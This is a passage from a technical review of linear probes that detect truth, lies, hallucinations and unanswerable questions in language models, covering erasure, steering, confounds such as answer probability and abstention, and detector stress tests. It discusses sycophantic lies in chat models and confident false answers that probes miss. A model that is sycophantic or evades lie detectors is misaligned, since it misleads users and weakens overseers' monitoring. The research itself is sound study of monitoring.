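$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

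Two probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0. If the first number in the test activations has a variance of 9, the second has a variance of 1, and they are uncorrelated, then the numerator of the weighted cosine is 9 − 1 = 8. Each probe's scores have a variance of 9 + 1 = 10, so the weighted cosine is 0.8. It is high because the probes' weights differ only on the second number, which varies much less than the first. If we swap the variances, the weighted cosine becomes −0.8.

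For each pair of domains, the researchers compared the transferred probe with a probe trained on the test domain. The weighted cosine between the two probes is the correlation between their scores on the test data. It closely fit transfer AUROC, with the $R^2$ of 0.98 reported earlier, while the ordinary cosine was low for some pairs with strong transfer. For example, the probe for definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth, although its ordinary cosine with the empirical-truth probe was close to zero.

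A follow-up paper by Ying and colleagues explains why the fit is so close. If the reference probe separates the test classes almost perfectly, its scores carry nearly the same information as the labels. For a transferred probe with separation $d$ on balanced classes, the weighted cosine is then

$$\cos_\Sigma \approx \frac{d}{\sqrt{4+d^2}} $$

This curve and the earlier formula for AUROC both rise steeply near $d = 0$ and then flatten in much the same way, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. The AUROC is roughly 0.5 plus 0.56 times the weighted cosine. In the follow-up, $R^2$ was above 0.93 in all eight combinations of model, layer and subject tested, but it dropped to 0.79 when the probes were differences of means.

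The derivation also makes the 0.98 limited evidence about the model. Computing the weighted cosine requires a reference probe trained on labelled examples from the test domain, and anyone with those labels could measure transfer directly. The weighted cosine therefore mostly restates the transfer result in geometric terms.

### Removing directions

To look for general and specific directions more directly, Ying and colleagues removed information from the activations and checked what probes could still detect. Their first procedure, Stratified INLP, works from the general to the specific:

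1. Train a probe on all the domains together and scale its direction to unit length, giving $v$.
2. Remove that direction from every activation by computing $h' = h - (h \cdot v)v$.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until there are five general directions.
4. Repeat the process for groups of related domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth.
5. With the shared directions gone, train probes on each domain separately to obtain four specific directions per domain.

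The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading, and the next four also worked well across domains. Most of the specific directions performed well in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere. This specificity depends on how thoroughly the earlier steps remove shared information, which the paper reports inconsistently. The main text lists 14 shared directions, but the appendix lists more than 20.

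Five general directions don't necessarily mean five general signals. The averages for true and false statements in a domain differ by a single vector, and successive probes can detect different parts of it, as happened with Li and colleagues' orthogonal probe. A specific direction could reflect writing style if Gemini wrote false logical statements slightly differently from true ones, and a probe using that direction would work only on that dataset. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the generated statements may contain such incidental features.

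The second procedure uses LEACE, an existing method that removes all linear information about a label while changing the activations as little as possible. The researchers chose one kind of truth, such as logical truth, and used LEACE to remove the information that separated its true statements from its false ones. They then trained new probes on the altered activations of every domain and tested each probe on all the other domains.

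Probes for the erased kind of truth fell to chance, as expected. Probes for the other kinds still performed perfectly in their own domains, even though probes had transferred well between all five kinds before the erasure. A probe for empirical truth could therefore work on logical truth even if the two don't depend on exactly the same information.

After erasure, many probes still worked on some of the other domains but failed completely on others, and the pattern depended on which kind of truth the researchers had removed. They take this as evidence for directions of intermediate generality. They also fitted a model in which each direction belongs to a particular group of domains, and a probe transfers from one domain to another to the extent that they share directions. The best fit gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains. However, the fit penalised the total number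 of dimensions and counted each shared direction only once, so it already somewhat favoured sharing.

### Steering with general and specific directions

A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the direction it finds. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

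$$\log P(\text{correct answer}) - \log P(\text{wrong answer})$$

before and after adding a direction at layer 15. Specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. In other words, the ratio between the two probabilities rose by about 5% in one case and fell by about 7% in the other.

The effects were largest when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and close to zero when it favoured the wrong one. The useful specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

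The researchers suggest that general directions may be sums of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model says. If so, a general direction could be good for monitoring a model but bad for steering it. They also offer a simpler explanation. SimpleQA tests factual knowledge, and most specific directions came from factual datasets, while the general direction also covered sycophancy. The specific direction for sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. A fairer comparison would use a general direction learned only from several factual datasets.

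Cho and colleagues found some evidence that specific directions matter. They learned a correctness direction from TruthfulQA and added it to the activations of Qwen2-7B while the model answered other questions from the same dataset. The error rate was 61% when they steered strongly against the direction and 52% when they steered strongly along it, while a random direction changed the rate by less than one percentage point. But they did not test whether steering along this direction also helps on other datasets.

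### Training can move the directions apart

Sycophantic lies seem to have become more distinct during post-training, which turns a base model that only continues text into a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues trained probes on ordinary kinds of truth and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The probes' directions were also less similar in the chat models.

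Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Their evidence is correlational, and the effect depends partly on the probe. In two Qwen models, the effect appeared only when they penalised the probe's large weights much more strongly. Training can also bring directions closer together, as it did for Laubrock's negated statements.

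### What transfer and joint training can establish

Azizian and colleagues concluded from poor transfer that the directions for different tasks are nearly orthogonal, whereas Ying and colleagues concluded from successful joint training that a general direction exists. Both results can hold because the experiments tested different things. When Azizian and colleagues left a task out of training, they tested whether a detector works on an unfamiliar task. The training data for Ying and colleagues' joint probe included sycophantic and inverted lies, so its success shows that one linear rule can cover several domains seen in training. Azizian and colleagues found much the same when they included every task in training.

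Ying and colleagues are right that poor transfer alone doesn't show that there is no general direction, as the first row of the table at the start of this section illustrates. Training a probe on one domain doesn't favor the general part of the signal when the specific part is just as useful there.

But successful joint training doesn't show that the model has a single concept of truth, either. The five ordinary kinds of truth already transferred to each other, so the joint probe had to combine roughly three signals, one for ordinary truth and one for each special kind of lying. If these signals were unrelated and a dedicated probe for each had an AUROC of 0.99, the pooled-probe formula gives a joint AUROC of 0.91. With dedicated probes at 0.999, the joint AUROC would be 0.96. Strong joint performance is therefore compatible with a general direction that is just a sum of specific ones, as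 Ying and colleagues suggest.

A better test is to train on several domains and hold out another. Cho and colleagues did this for answer correctness, testing on SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA (everyday questions) and FEVER (factual claims). The table gives the average AUROC across the three datasets.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on three datasets, excluding the test set |
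|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |

This is better evidence of sharing than results from joint training that includes the test domain, since these probes were trained on no examples from the test set. The improvement was small in GPT-2 Large and two smaller GPT-2 models. All three are base models with under a billion parameters, so either their size or their lack of instruction tuning could be responsible. The averages also leave out HaluEval, on which the TruthfulQA probes scored below chance.

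Part of the improvement probably comes from which datasets the researchers added. In Qwen2-7B, detectors trained on the test datasets themselves scored about 0.94. If every pair of datasets overlapped as much as the 0.66 for TruthfulQA implies, the formula for unseen datasets predicts an AUROC of about 0.72 after training on three. The actual AUROC was 0.91, so the added datasets, which mostly test ordinary knowledge, probably resemble the test sets more than TruthfulQA does.

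Even a direction that works across many domains may not represent truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight earlier linear probes, which differed mainly in their training data, on three new tests. In each test, truth conflicted with a different property: how likely the text was, whether it matched the beliefs of a character the model was playing, or whether it followed instructions. Every probe failed at least one test. A new probe, trained on simple facts and on examples where the correct answer conflicted with an instruction, passed all three.

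The joint probe of Ying and colleagues may have learned something similar to instruction-following. False statements violate an ordinary request for a fact, and true statements violate a request to be dishonest, so a signal for violated expectations would fit the labels under both prompts. That signal would not obviously explain the sycophantic lies, because there the user always gets the answer they favoured. The joint probe could therefore be combining at least two signals.

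The choice of labels also matters. von Klinski and colleagues count a false claim as a lie even when the model is playing a character who believes it, because a user would still receive false information. Ying and colleagues count the true statement as the lie under the inverted prompt. Probes trained under these two rules could need to give the same sentence opposite scores, even if the model represented it in the same way.

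Every domain in these experiments is a kind of truth or lying, so the results don't show whether general and specific directions also exist side by side for unanswerable questions or false premises. Ying and colleagues suggest that the pattern might extend to sentiment, toxicity and intent, but they did not test this. To look for a signal specific to answerability, researchers could use the erasure method to remove the information about false answers, then check whether new probes still detect unanswerable questions.

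## The case that probes detect something correlated with the conditions

A probe that works on several conditions may detect only a correlate they share, meaning some other property that usually accompanies them. For example, a model often has no stored fact to draw on when a question is unanswerable, and also when it gives a wrong answer.

Suppose 80% of unanswerable questions, 80% of false answers and 20% of normal cases have this property. A probe that detects only this property has an AUROC of 0.80 on both conditions, whichever one it was trained on. The ratio of transfer to dedicated scores, used earlier to estimate how much two conditions share, would then be 1, indicating a perfectly shared direction. But the probe would miss every false answer that lacks the property.

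High scores and good transfer therefore can't show whether a probe detects a condition or something correlated with it. The useful tests look at cases where the two don't occur together. Researchers have run such tests for four possible correlates: the recall of stored knowledge, misleading associations in the training data, the probability of the answer, and the tendency to abstain.

### Recall of stored knowledge

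*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) argues that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject of a question, not whether its answer is true. A model that associates Barack Obama with Chicago may say that he was born there, and it reaches this false answer in much the same way as it reaches true ones. If the question is about an obscure person, the model has nothing to recall and guesses a city.

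The researchers turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into 12,293 unfinished sentences and had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete them. They then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

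The table gives the AUROC of detectors trained and tested on correct answers and one kind of error.

| What the detector reads | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
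| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

An overall score would hide this weakness. Only 16% of LLaMA's errors were associated, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones would score 0.89 overall. For the most popular subjects, however, the share of associated errors was about 29%.

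Pooling training data can also make a probe worse, even within one condition. When Cheang and colleagues trained a probe on a mixture of both kinds of error, its AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

They found the same division when they fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly.

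An AUROC of 0.69 is above chance, but the way the researchers sorted the errors makes it weaker evidence that the activations contain information about truth. Every associated error depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does. Suppose half the correct answers are also above that average, and the associated errors are distributed like that half. A detector that measured only dependence on the subject would then have an AUROC of 0.75, which is higher than any probe achieved on associated errors.

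A better reply is that the last-token probe read the model's final layer, where activations may mostly reflect the coming output. The probes that Jayabahu trained only on conversations with allies followed the true answer in middle layers and reversed only in later ones, so a probe in a middle layer might have done better on associated errors.

Recall also doesn't explain several results from earlier sections. Lavi and colleagues' directions worked on RepLiQA, whose questions a model can't answer from memory. Adding "not" to a statement about a city leaves the association between city and country intact, but Laubrock's probes for negated statements separated true from false perfectly. So recall is a good explanation of why probes detect wrong answers to factual questions, but it can't be the only signal they use.

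*H-Neurons* (2025) identifies a set of neurons whose activity detects hallucinations in familiar trivia, in a new domain and in answers about facts absent from any training data. These tests don't separate associated errors from other errors, so a detector of failed recall could succeed on all three.

### Associations in the training data

Cheang and colleagues had to infer which errors came from misleading associations. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created the associations themselves. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They linked surnames to some of these attributes, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. They set the probability that a person's attribute would match the surname, and otherwise picked the attribute at random.

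The researchers trained small language models on descriptions of half these people and kept others for testing. They compared five ways of detecting hallucinations, including a linear probe and several measures of the model's uncertainty. Some methods worked well when surnames carried no information about a person's attributes. As the link between surnames and attributes grew stronger, all the methods became less accurate, and most performed poorly when surnames determined attributes 90% of the time. The same happened when the researchers taught the invented facts to SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing model.

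Part of this failure is unavoidable. If a person was absent from the training data, nothing in the model can show whether a guess based on their surname is right. At most, a detector could identify that the person was absent. This is harder when the surname is strongly linked to one answer, because the surname alone is then enough to produce a confident response.

Wang and colleagues also prove a version of this in a simplified setting. In part of the input space, an example's position predicts its label 99% of the time, and elsewhere the labels are random. They consider a class of models that fit their training data exactly but still generalise. As the training set grows, the confidence of these models on new examples approaches 0.98 in the predictable region and 0 elsewhere, on a scale from 0 to 1. A detector with any confidence threshold below 0.98 will therefore classify new examples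 from the predictable region as training examples. The proof covers detectors that use confidence, but not probes, which can use information in the activations that doesn't affect confidence.

To test real models, the researchers used SimpleQA and measured how often the things named in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. They divided the questions into five groups by this overlap. In GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, every detector became less accurate as the overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the highest group. GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 also answered more consistently and reported more confidence when the overlap was high.

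Overlap is only a rough proxy for a misleading association. Two things may appear together because they are related, and questions about such pairs may differ from other questions in more than overlap. The experiment with invented people is stronger evidence because it varied only the surnames' influence.

Cheang and colleagues trained probes on confident errors that came with strong associations, and the best AUROC was 0.69. This is evidence against the explanation that probes miss such errors because their training data contain too few of them. On that explanation, a probe learns to treat weak associations as a sign of error because the wrong answers it was trained on rarely come with strong ones, so more examples of confident, associated errors should improve it.

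Other kinds of detector may suit these errors better. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) distinguishes models that lack a fact from models that have it but follow a competing association. Methods that change keywords in the question and observe the effect were particularly good at detecting the second problem. Methods based on activations or uncertainty did better on GSM8K, and no family of methods was best on every benchmark.

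### The probability of the answer

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that probes for correctness detect the probability a model assigns to an answer. A model can express one answer in many ways, such as "1940" or "It became law in 1940". They call the set of all such responses the answer's basin, and their total probability its mass.

According to the hypothesis, the activation at the end of a question reflects how concentrated the model's probability is on a few answers. They measure this as the chance that two independently sampled answers agree:

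$$C = \sum_a m(a)^2$$

where $m(a)$ is the mass of answer $a$. If a model answers "1940" 70% of the time, "1937" 20% and "1929" 10%, the concentration is 0.54. If the three are equally likely, it is 0.33. Once the model has given an answer, the activation reflects the mass of that particular answer.

A model may spread its probability over many answers when a question is unanswerable, when it rests on a false premise, or when the model doesn't have the relevant fact. A probe that detects this spread would detect some cases of each condition, which could explain why one probe detects several. It would miss a question with a false premise that the model answers the same way every time.

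The probes detected concentration. Given two new GSM8K questions, they identified the one with the more concentrated answers 75% to 78% of the time in four models. On questions about social bias and safety, they did so 63% to 74% of the time.

Yu and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate correctness from probability. They trained some probes on pairs where the correct answer was much more likely than the wrong one, and others on pairs where it was much less likely. Both groups of probes learned to score correct answers higher. The researchers then used each probe to answer new multiple-choice questions. As a baseline, they chose the answer whose text had the highest average probability per token. Across four models and three datasets, the first group of probes always beat the baseline and the second always did worse.

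This shows that the probes relied heavily on probability, but it doesn't show that the activations lack a separate signal for correctness. The researchers chose the pairs with the largest differences in mass, so in the second group a probe could fit the training data almost perfectly by preferring the less likely answer. Because a probe learns the easiest rule that works, it would learn this one if correctness was harder to detect, even if the activations encoded both.

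They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, with the more likely one as the positive example. The table gives the percentage of four-option ARC-Challenge questions that each method answered correctly.

| Model | Baseline | Probe trained only on wrong answers | Probe trained on pairs with large differences in mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4 | 81.0 | 82.1 |
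| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6 | 69.7 | 73.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4 | 83.3 | 86.6 |

The best evidence for the hypothesis is that probes trained only on wrong answers did almost as well as those trained on any answers with a large difference in mass. But these probes could have learned plausibility instead, because the more likely of two wrong answers is usually also the more plausible. The baseline is also weak, because it scored each answer separately, while the researchers calculated the masses by showing the model all the options together.

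The hypothesis makes a similar prediction about steering. The researchers added the difference between the mean activations for correct and wrong answers to Gemma-3-4B's activations. This favoured whichever answer was already more likely, even when it was wrong. Ying and colleagues' steering effects also depended on which answer the model already preferred.

A strong version of the hypothesis, that probes detect only probability, faces two problems. One comes from a further test by Yu and colleagues, in which Qwen2.5-3B wrote 128 solutions to each GSM8K problem and a probe chose one. The probe chose a correct solution 79% of the time when trained on problems where the correct answer was more common, and 71% of the time when trained on problems where a wrong answer was more common. If the second probe had only learned to prefer rare answers, we might expect it to score much lower. But the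 test used only 188 problems, and when nearly all the solutions to a problem are correct, almost any choice will be correct.

The other problem with the probability explanation is more serious. In one of their tests, von Klinski and colleagues gave each model a series of wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers, so the model came to expect another wrong answer. Their new probe passed this test, so it can't have relied on probability alone.

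*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes might track coherence or likelihood. It also compares falsehoods that people in an earlier era believed with falsehoods they did not. The direction separating the two groups was nearly orthogonal to the truth probe. This suggests that the truth probe detects something other than at least one form of plausibility, though low cosine similarity is weak evidence on its own.

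### The tendency to abstain

The last candidate matters most for answerability. A model that recognises an unanswerable question may prepare to decline it, and a probe could detect either the recognition or the preparation. This ambiguity is hard to avoid in Lavi and colleagues' work, because they chose their direction for its effect on the word "unanswerable".

They then added the direction to the models' activations at different strengths, or subtracted it, and recorded how often the models abstained. The table gives averages across the datasets.

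| Intervention | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Abstention on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direction added at strength 2 | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Direction subtracted at strength 2 | 19.4% | 2.0% |

The direction clearly affects abstention, but this fits both explanations. Adding it could make the model treat the passage as lacking an answer and therefore abstain as instructed. It could also trigger the word "unanswerable" directly, regardless of what the model has computed about the passage.

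Subtracting the same vector from every activation leaves the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions unchanged. If unanswerable questions started further along the direction, they would still be further along it afterwards, and the model would still abstain on more of them. The 19.4% is therefore not evidence of a second signal that survives the subtraction.

Separating recognition from response requires cases where the model answers an unanswerable question or declines an answerable one. Slobodkin and colleagues studied cases of the first kind, and their probe detected most unanswerable questions even when the prompt led the model to answer them.

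Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's abstentions on SelfAware also have almost nothing to do with answerability, since it abstains on about 24% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones. A linear probe can still distinguish the two kinds of question with an average accuracy of 97%. Along the difference of means for answerability, the unanswerable questions that the model answers lie slightly further towards the unanswerable side than those it declines. If this direction reflected abstention, the declined questions should lie further towards that side. However, the abstention results rely on a small language model's judgements of which replies were abstentions. The wording of SelfAware's questions also gives away much of whether they are answerable, so the probe may be detecting wording rather than the model's recognition that a question is unanswerable.

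Du and Hu provide a cleaner comparison with their impossible mathematics and programming problems. Besides a direction for impossibility, they computed one for the model's behaviour by taking the difference in mean activations between impossible problems where the reply acknowledged the impossibility and those where the model answered anyway. Because all these problems were impossible, the behaviour direction could reflect only differences in the response or in how strongly the model represented the impossibility.

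The two directions were related but far from identical, with an average cosine of 0.40 and a range of 0.16 to 0.59 across six combinations of model and dataset. Estimation error may have lowered these figures, as explained earlier. The impossibility direction had a cosine of only 0.09 with the direction that makes models refuse harmful requests, so it doesn't represent refusal in general.

Adding the impossibility direction made some models treat valid problems as invalid, and subtracting it did the reverse. In the combinations that worked well, the impossibility direction changed behaviour 33 to 52 percentage points more often than a random direction did. This range overstates the typical effect, because the researchers counted a combination as working well only if the difference was at least 30 points. Still, the results suggest these models have a signal for impossibility that can influence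 the reply but often doesn't.

Models may instead recognise different problems separately but respond to them through a common mechanism. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) computes directions for three reasons to abstain: an ambiguous question, a gap in the model's knowledge and a harmful request. It computes them from pairs of prompts that differ in a single element, and finds that they partly overlap. It also describes work by Joad and colleagues, who found that adding any of several distinct refusal directions had similar effects, and attributed this to a shared core. A pooled probe could work by detecting that core, but it would then miss the cases where a warning is most useful, when the model answers anyway.

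Refusals can also distort the results of probes for wrong answers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* counted refusals as wrong answers, and Llama 3.2 3B refused 63% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions. The probe beat the best prediction from the prompt alone by 24.9 points. Without the refusals, it still led by 20.8 points, so about 83% of the original lead came from telling right answers from wrong ones. In Qwen3, by contrast, the evidence was consistent with the probe mainly detecting refusal.

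### Directions that detect and directions that steer

Lavi and colleagues' method assumes that the direction with the greatest effect on abstention is a good one for detecting unanswerable questions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this kind of assumption on truthfulness and sentiment. They compared a range of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\theta$$

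where $\theta$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each class and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the direction avoids noisy parts of the activation. When $\lambda$ is very large, it becomes the difference of means. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the strength of each direction so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

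In three models, the best directions for detection had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89. The directions that steered best were closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means, but for sentiment it steered about as well, so the gap depends on the concept.

A strong steering effect is therefore poor evidence that a direction is the best detector. Lavi and colleagues' intervention shows that their direction influences the reply, but not that it is the model's main representation of answerability.

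Sadeghi and Becker also studied a direction for "unknown" using 4,000 PopQA questions. They collected six answers to each question and counted it as unknown if none was correct. Each model had declined to answer between 68% and 92% of its unknown questions, so the direction mostly separated declined questions from those answered correctly.

They then added the direction and measured how much more often the models abstained. They called an error uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of five further samples, and confident if it did so in at least four.

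| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +44 points | +5 points | +7 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +30 points | +4 points | +3 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | +18 points | +2 points | +1 point |

The direction affected confident errors about as little as correct answers. Random directions of comparable strength also moved uncertain errors, but only by 1 to 9 points. Similarly, after Cheang and colleagues' refusal training, the model refused at about the same rate for associated errors and correct answers. The sceptical explanations therefore all imply that a probe is likely to miss false answers that the model gives confidently because it has a strong association to draw on.

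### When a probe adds to the model's own output

A probe may be unnecessary if it detects something that also shapes the model's reply. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave models a set of premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning.

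The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "yes" for every conclusion, valid or not. But its score for "yes" usually exceeded its score for "no" by a larger gap when the conclusion was valid. Choosing a better threshold for this gap raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy of replies | AUROC of the yes-or-no gap | AUROC of a probe | Accuracy of the gap with a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
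| 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 81.0% |
| 4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 92.7% |
| 8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94.2% |

The probe's advantage shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest. The 8B model's replies were less accurate than the 4B model's mainly because 113 of the 8B replies contained neither "yes" nor "no".

The probe also relied partly on a correlate of validity. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe could still identify valid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.817, presumably because many of the altered conclusions sounded implausible. For alterations that only swapped the roles of things in the sentence, the AUROC was 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them. So the probe did detect validity, but less well than an overall score suggests.

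They ruled out plausibility as a cue in a second task, where the model read a series of moves on a grid and judged a claim about the final position. The false positions were the true endpoints of other routes, so the claim alone did not show whether it was true. On routes of two or three moves, the smallest model's yes-or-no gap had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe had 0.704. On routes of four to six moves, the figures fell to 0.538 and 0.581, neither much better than chance.

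These results suggest that a probe improves accuracy when the activations contain information missing from the output scores, as on the short routes. If the yes-or-no gap ranks cases well but the model gives the same answer to nearly all of them, a new threshold fixes most of the problem. If neither the gap nor the probe does much better than chance, access to activations won't help.

A probe may be worth using even if it is no more accurate than scores taken from the model's output, because it can read activations from the model's ordinary work. Output scores require asking the model a separate question about each condition. Wagner found that a model's output also reveals answerability if the prompt asks about it. One probe for three conditions could avoid three such questions for every input.

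When a model writes its own answer, simple features of the text can reveal failures better than a probe does. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them, and had two stronger language models grade the results. For the 4B model, a detector that used ten simple text features, such as length and format, had an AUROC of 0.947, while a probe scored 0.818. The model's failures were often fragments or half-finished conclusions, which a reader could spot without looking at the activations.

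## Wrong answers, unanswerable questions and false premises compared in the same models

Wagner comes closest to comparing the three conditions using the same models, token position and kind of probe. The study compares wrong answers with unanswerable questions in five models, then tests the answerability probes on questions with false premises.

### Right, wrong and unanswerable

The models have between 2 and 14 billion parameters. Wagner gave each one 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions (120 of each for Qwen2.5-3B) from SelfAware, a dataset whose unanswerable questions have no determinate answer. The models had to answer in a few words, and Wagner marked their replies to the answerable questions by matching them against the dataset's listed answers. This produced three groups: answerable questions the model got right, answerable questions it got wrong, and unanswerable questions.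 The models got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right.

Wagner then trained logistic probes on the model's confidence in its output, measured by the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy of the first token. Other probes used the activation at the last token of the prompt. For each kind of input, one probe predicted whether an answer would be correct and another predicted whether the question was answerable. The models always chose the most likely next token, so each model could give only one answer to each question, and the activation before it could in principle reveal whether that answer would be right.

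The table gives AUROCs on held-out questions.

| Model | Correctness from confidence | Correctness from activations | Answerability from confidence | Answerability from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

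Probes on activations detected unanswerable questions almost perfectly in every model. They predicted correctness well in the three larger models, but in the two smallest the 95% intervals included 0.5. Confidence predicted correctness fairly well in most models but predicted answerability poorly in all of them.

The poor result for confidence depends partly on how often the models were wrong. Confidence was much higher for correct answers than for wrong answers or unanswerable questions, which barely differed. The AUROC for answerability is an average of the AUROCs for correct and wrong answers, each compared with unanswerable questions and weighted by the number of answers. If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread, Wagner's group averages for Llama imply an AUROC of about 0.82 for correct answers and 0.54 for wrong ones. With 42% of answers correct, the weighted average is 0.66, close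 to the reported 0.67. If Llama had answered 90% of the questions correctly with the same group averages, the AUROC would have been about 0.80. Confidence may therefore predict answerability better in more accurate models.

### Where wrong answers fall

Wagner also reports each group's average score, measured in standard deviations from a calibration set's average. These are the figures for Gemma 2 2B.

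| Score | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability, from activations | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

In all five models, wrong answers are close to unanswerable questions in confidence but close to correct answers in answerability. The three groups therefore form an L on a graph of confidence against answerability. The answerability scores of correct and wrong answers differ by at most 0.12 standard deviations, while those of wrong answers and unanswerable questions differ by at least 1.67.

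The labels could have produced this result. The answerability probe was trained with both correct and wrong answers labeled "answerable", which discouraged it from separating them. To test this explanation, Wagner retrained the probe on only correct answers and unanswerable questions, so the training data no longer indicated how to classify wrong answers. If the models represented questions they were about to get wrong much like unanswerable ones, the new probe would have given the two groups similar scores.

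The new probe separated wrong answers from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98 in every model. On average, wrong answers lay 71% to 85% of the way from unanswerable questions to correct answers, so the labels can't explain why wrong answers resemble correct ones on this score.

The new probe also ranked correct answers above wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.70. This is the most direct evidence available on whether wrong answers and unanswerable questions share a direction, though Wagner treats the effect as mild. In the terms used earlier, correct answers are the normal cases, unanswerable questions are the training condition, and wrong answers are the unseen condition, so these AUROCs measure transfer from unanswerable questions to wrong answers. In the three larger models, comparing this transfer with the dedicated correctness probe gives an estimated cosine of 0.45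 to 0.49. The dedicated probes in the two smallest models are too weak for a useful estimate.

The two directions seem to overlap moderately. Wrong answers and unanswerable questions are still easy to tell apart because a wrong answer shifts the activation much less, and only part of that smaller shift lies along the answerability direction. The overlap is also too weak for one probe to replace the other. In Llama, assuming Gaussian scores with equal spread, the answerability probe would catch about 18% of wrong answers at a threshold that flags 5% of correct answers, while the correctness probe would catch about 51%.

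These estimates rest on few examples, because the held-out data contained only 36 to 54 wrong answers per model. For Llama, with 42 wrong answers and roughly 33 correct ones, an AUROC of 0.70 has a 95% interval of about 0.58 to 0.82. The models are also small, and probes for correctness worked much better at 7 billion parameters and above than at 2 or 3 billion. The relationship between the two directions could change again in larger models.

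The overlap could also come mainly from low-confidence errors, since high-confidence errors behaved much like correct answers when Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown". Testing this explanation would require more wrong answers than Wagner had.

A probe's training data determines how much of the overlap it picks up. When Wagner included wrong answers among the answerable examples, the difference between correct and wrong answers almost disappeared. A team that wants to detect only unanswerable questions should do the same, but one that wants a pooled probe should label wrong answers as positive, because an answerability probe will miss most of them.

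### How much the wording explains

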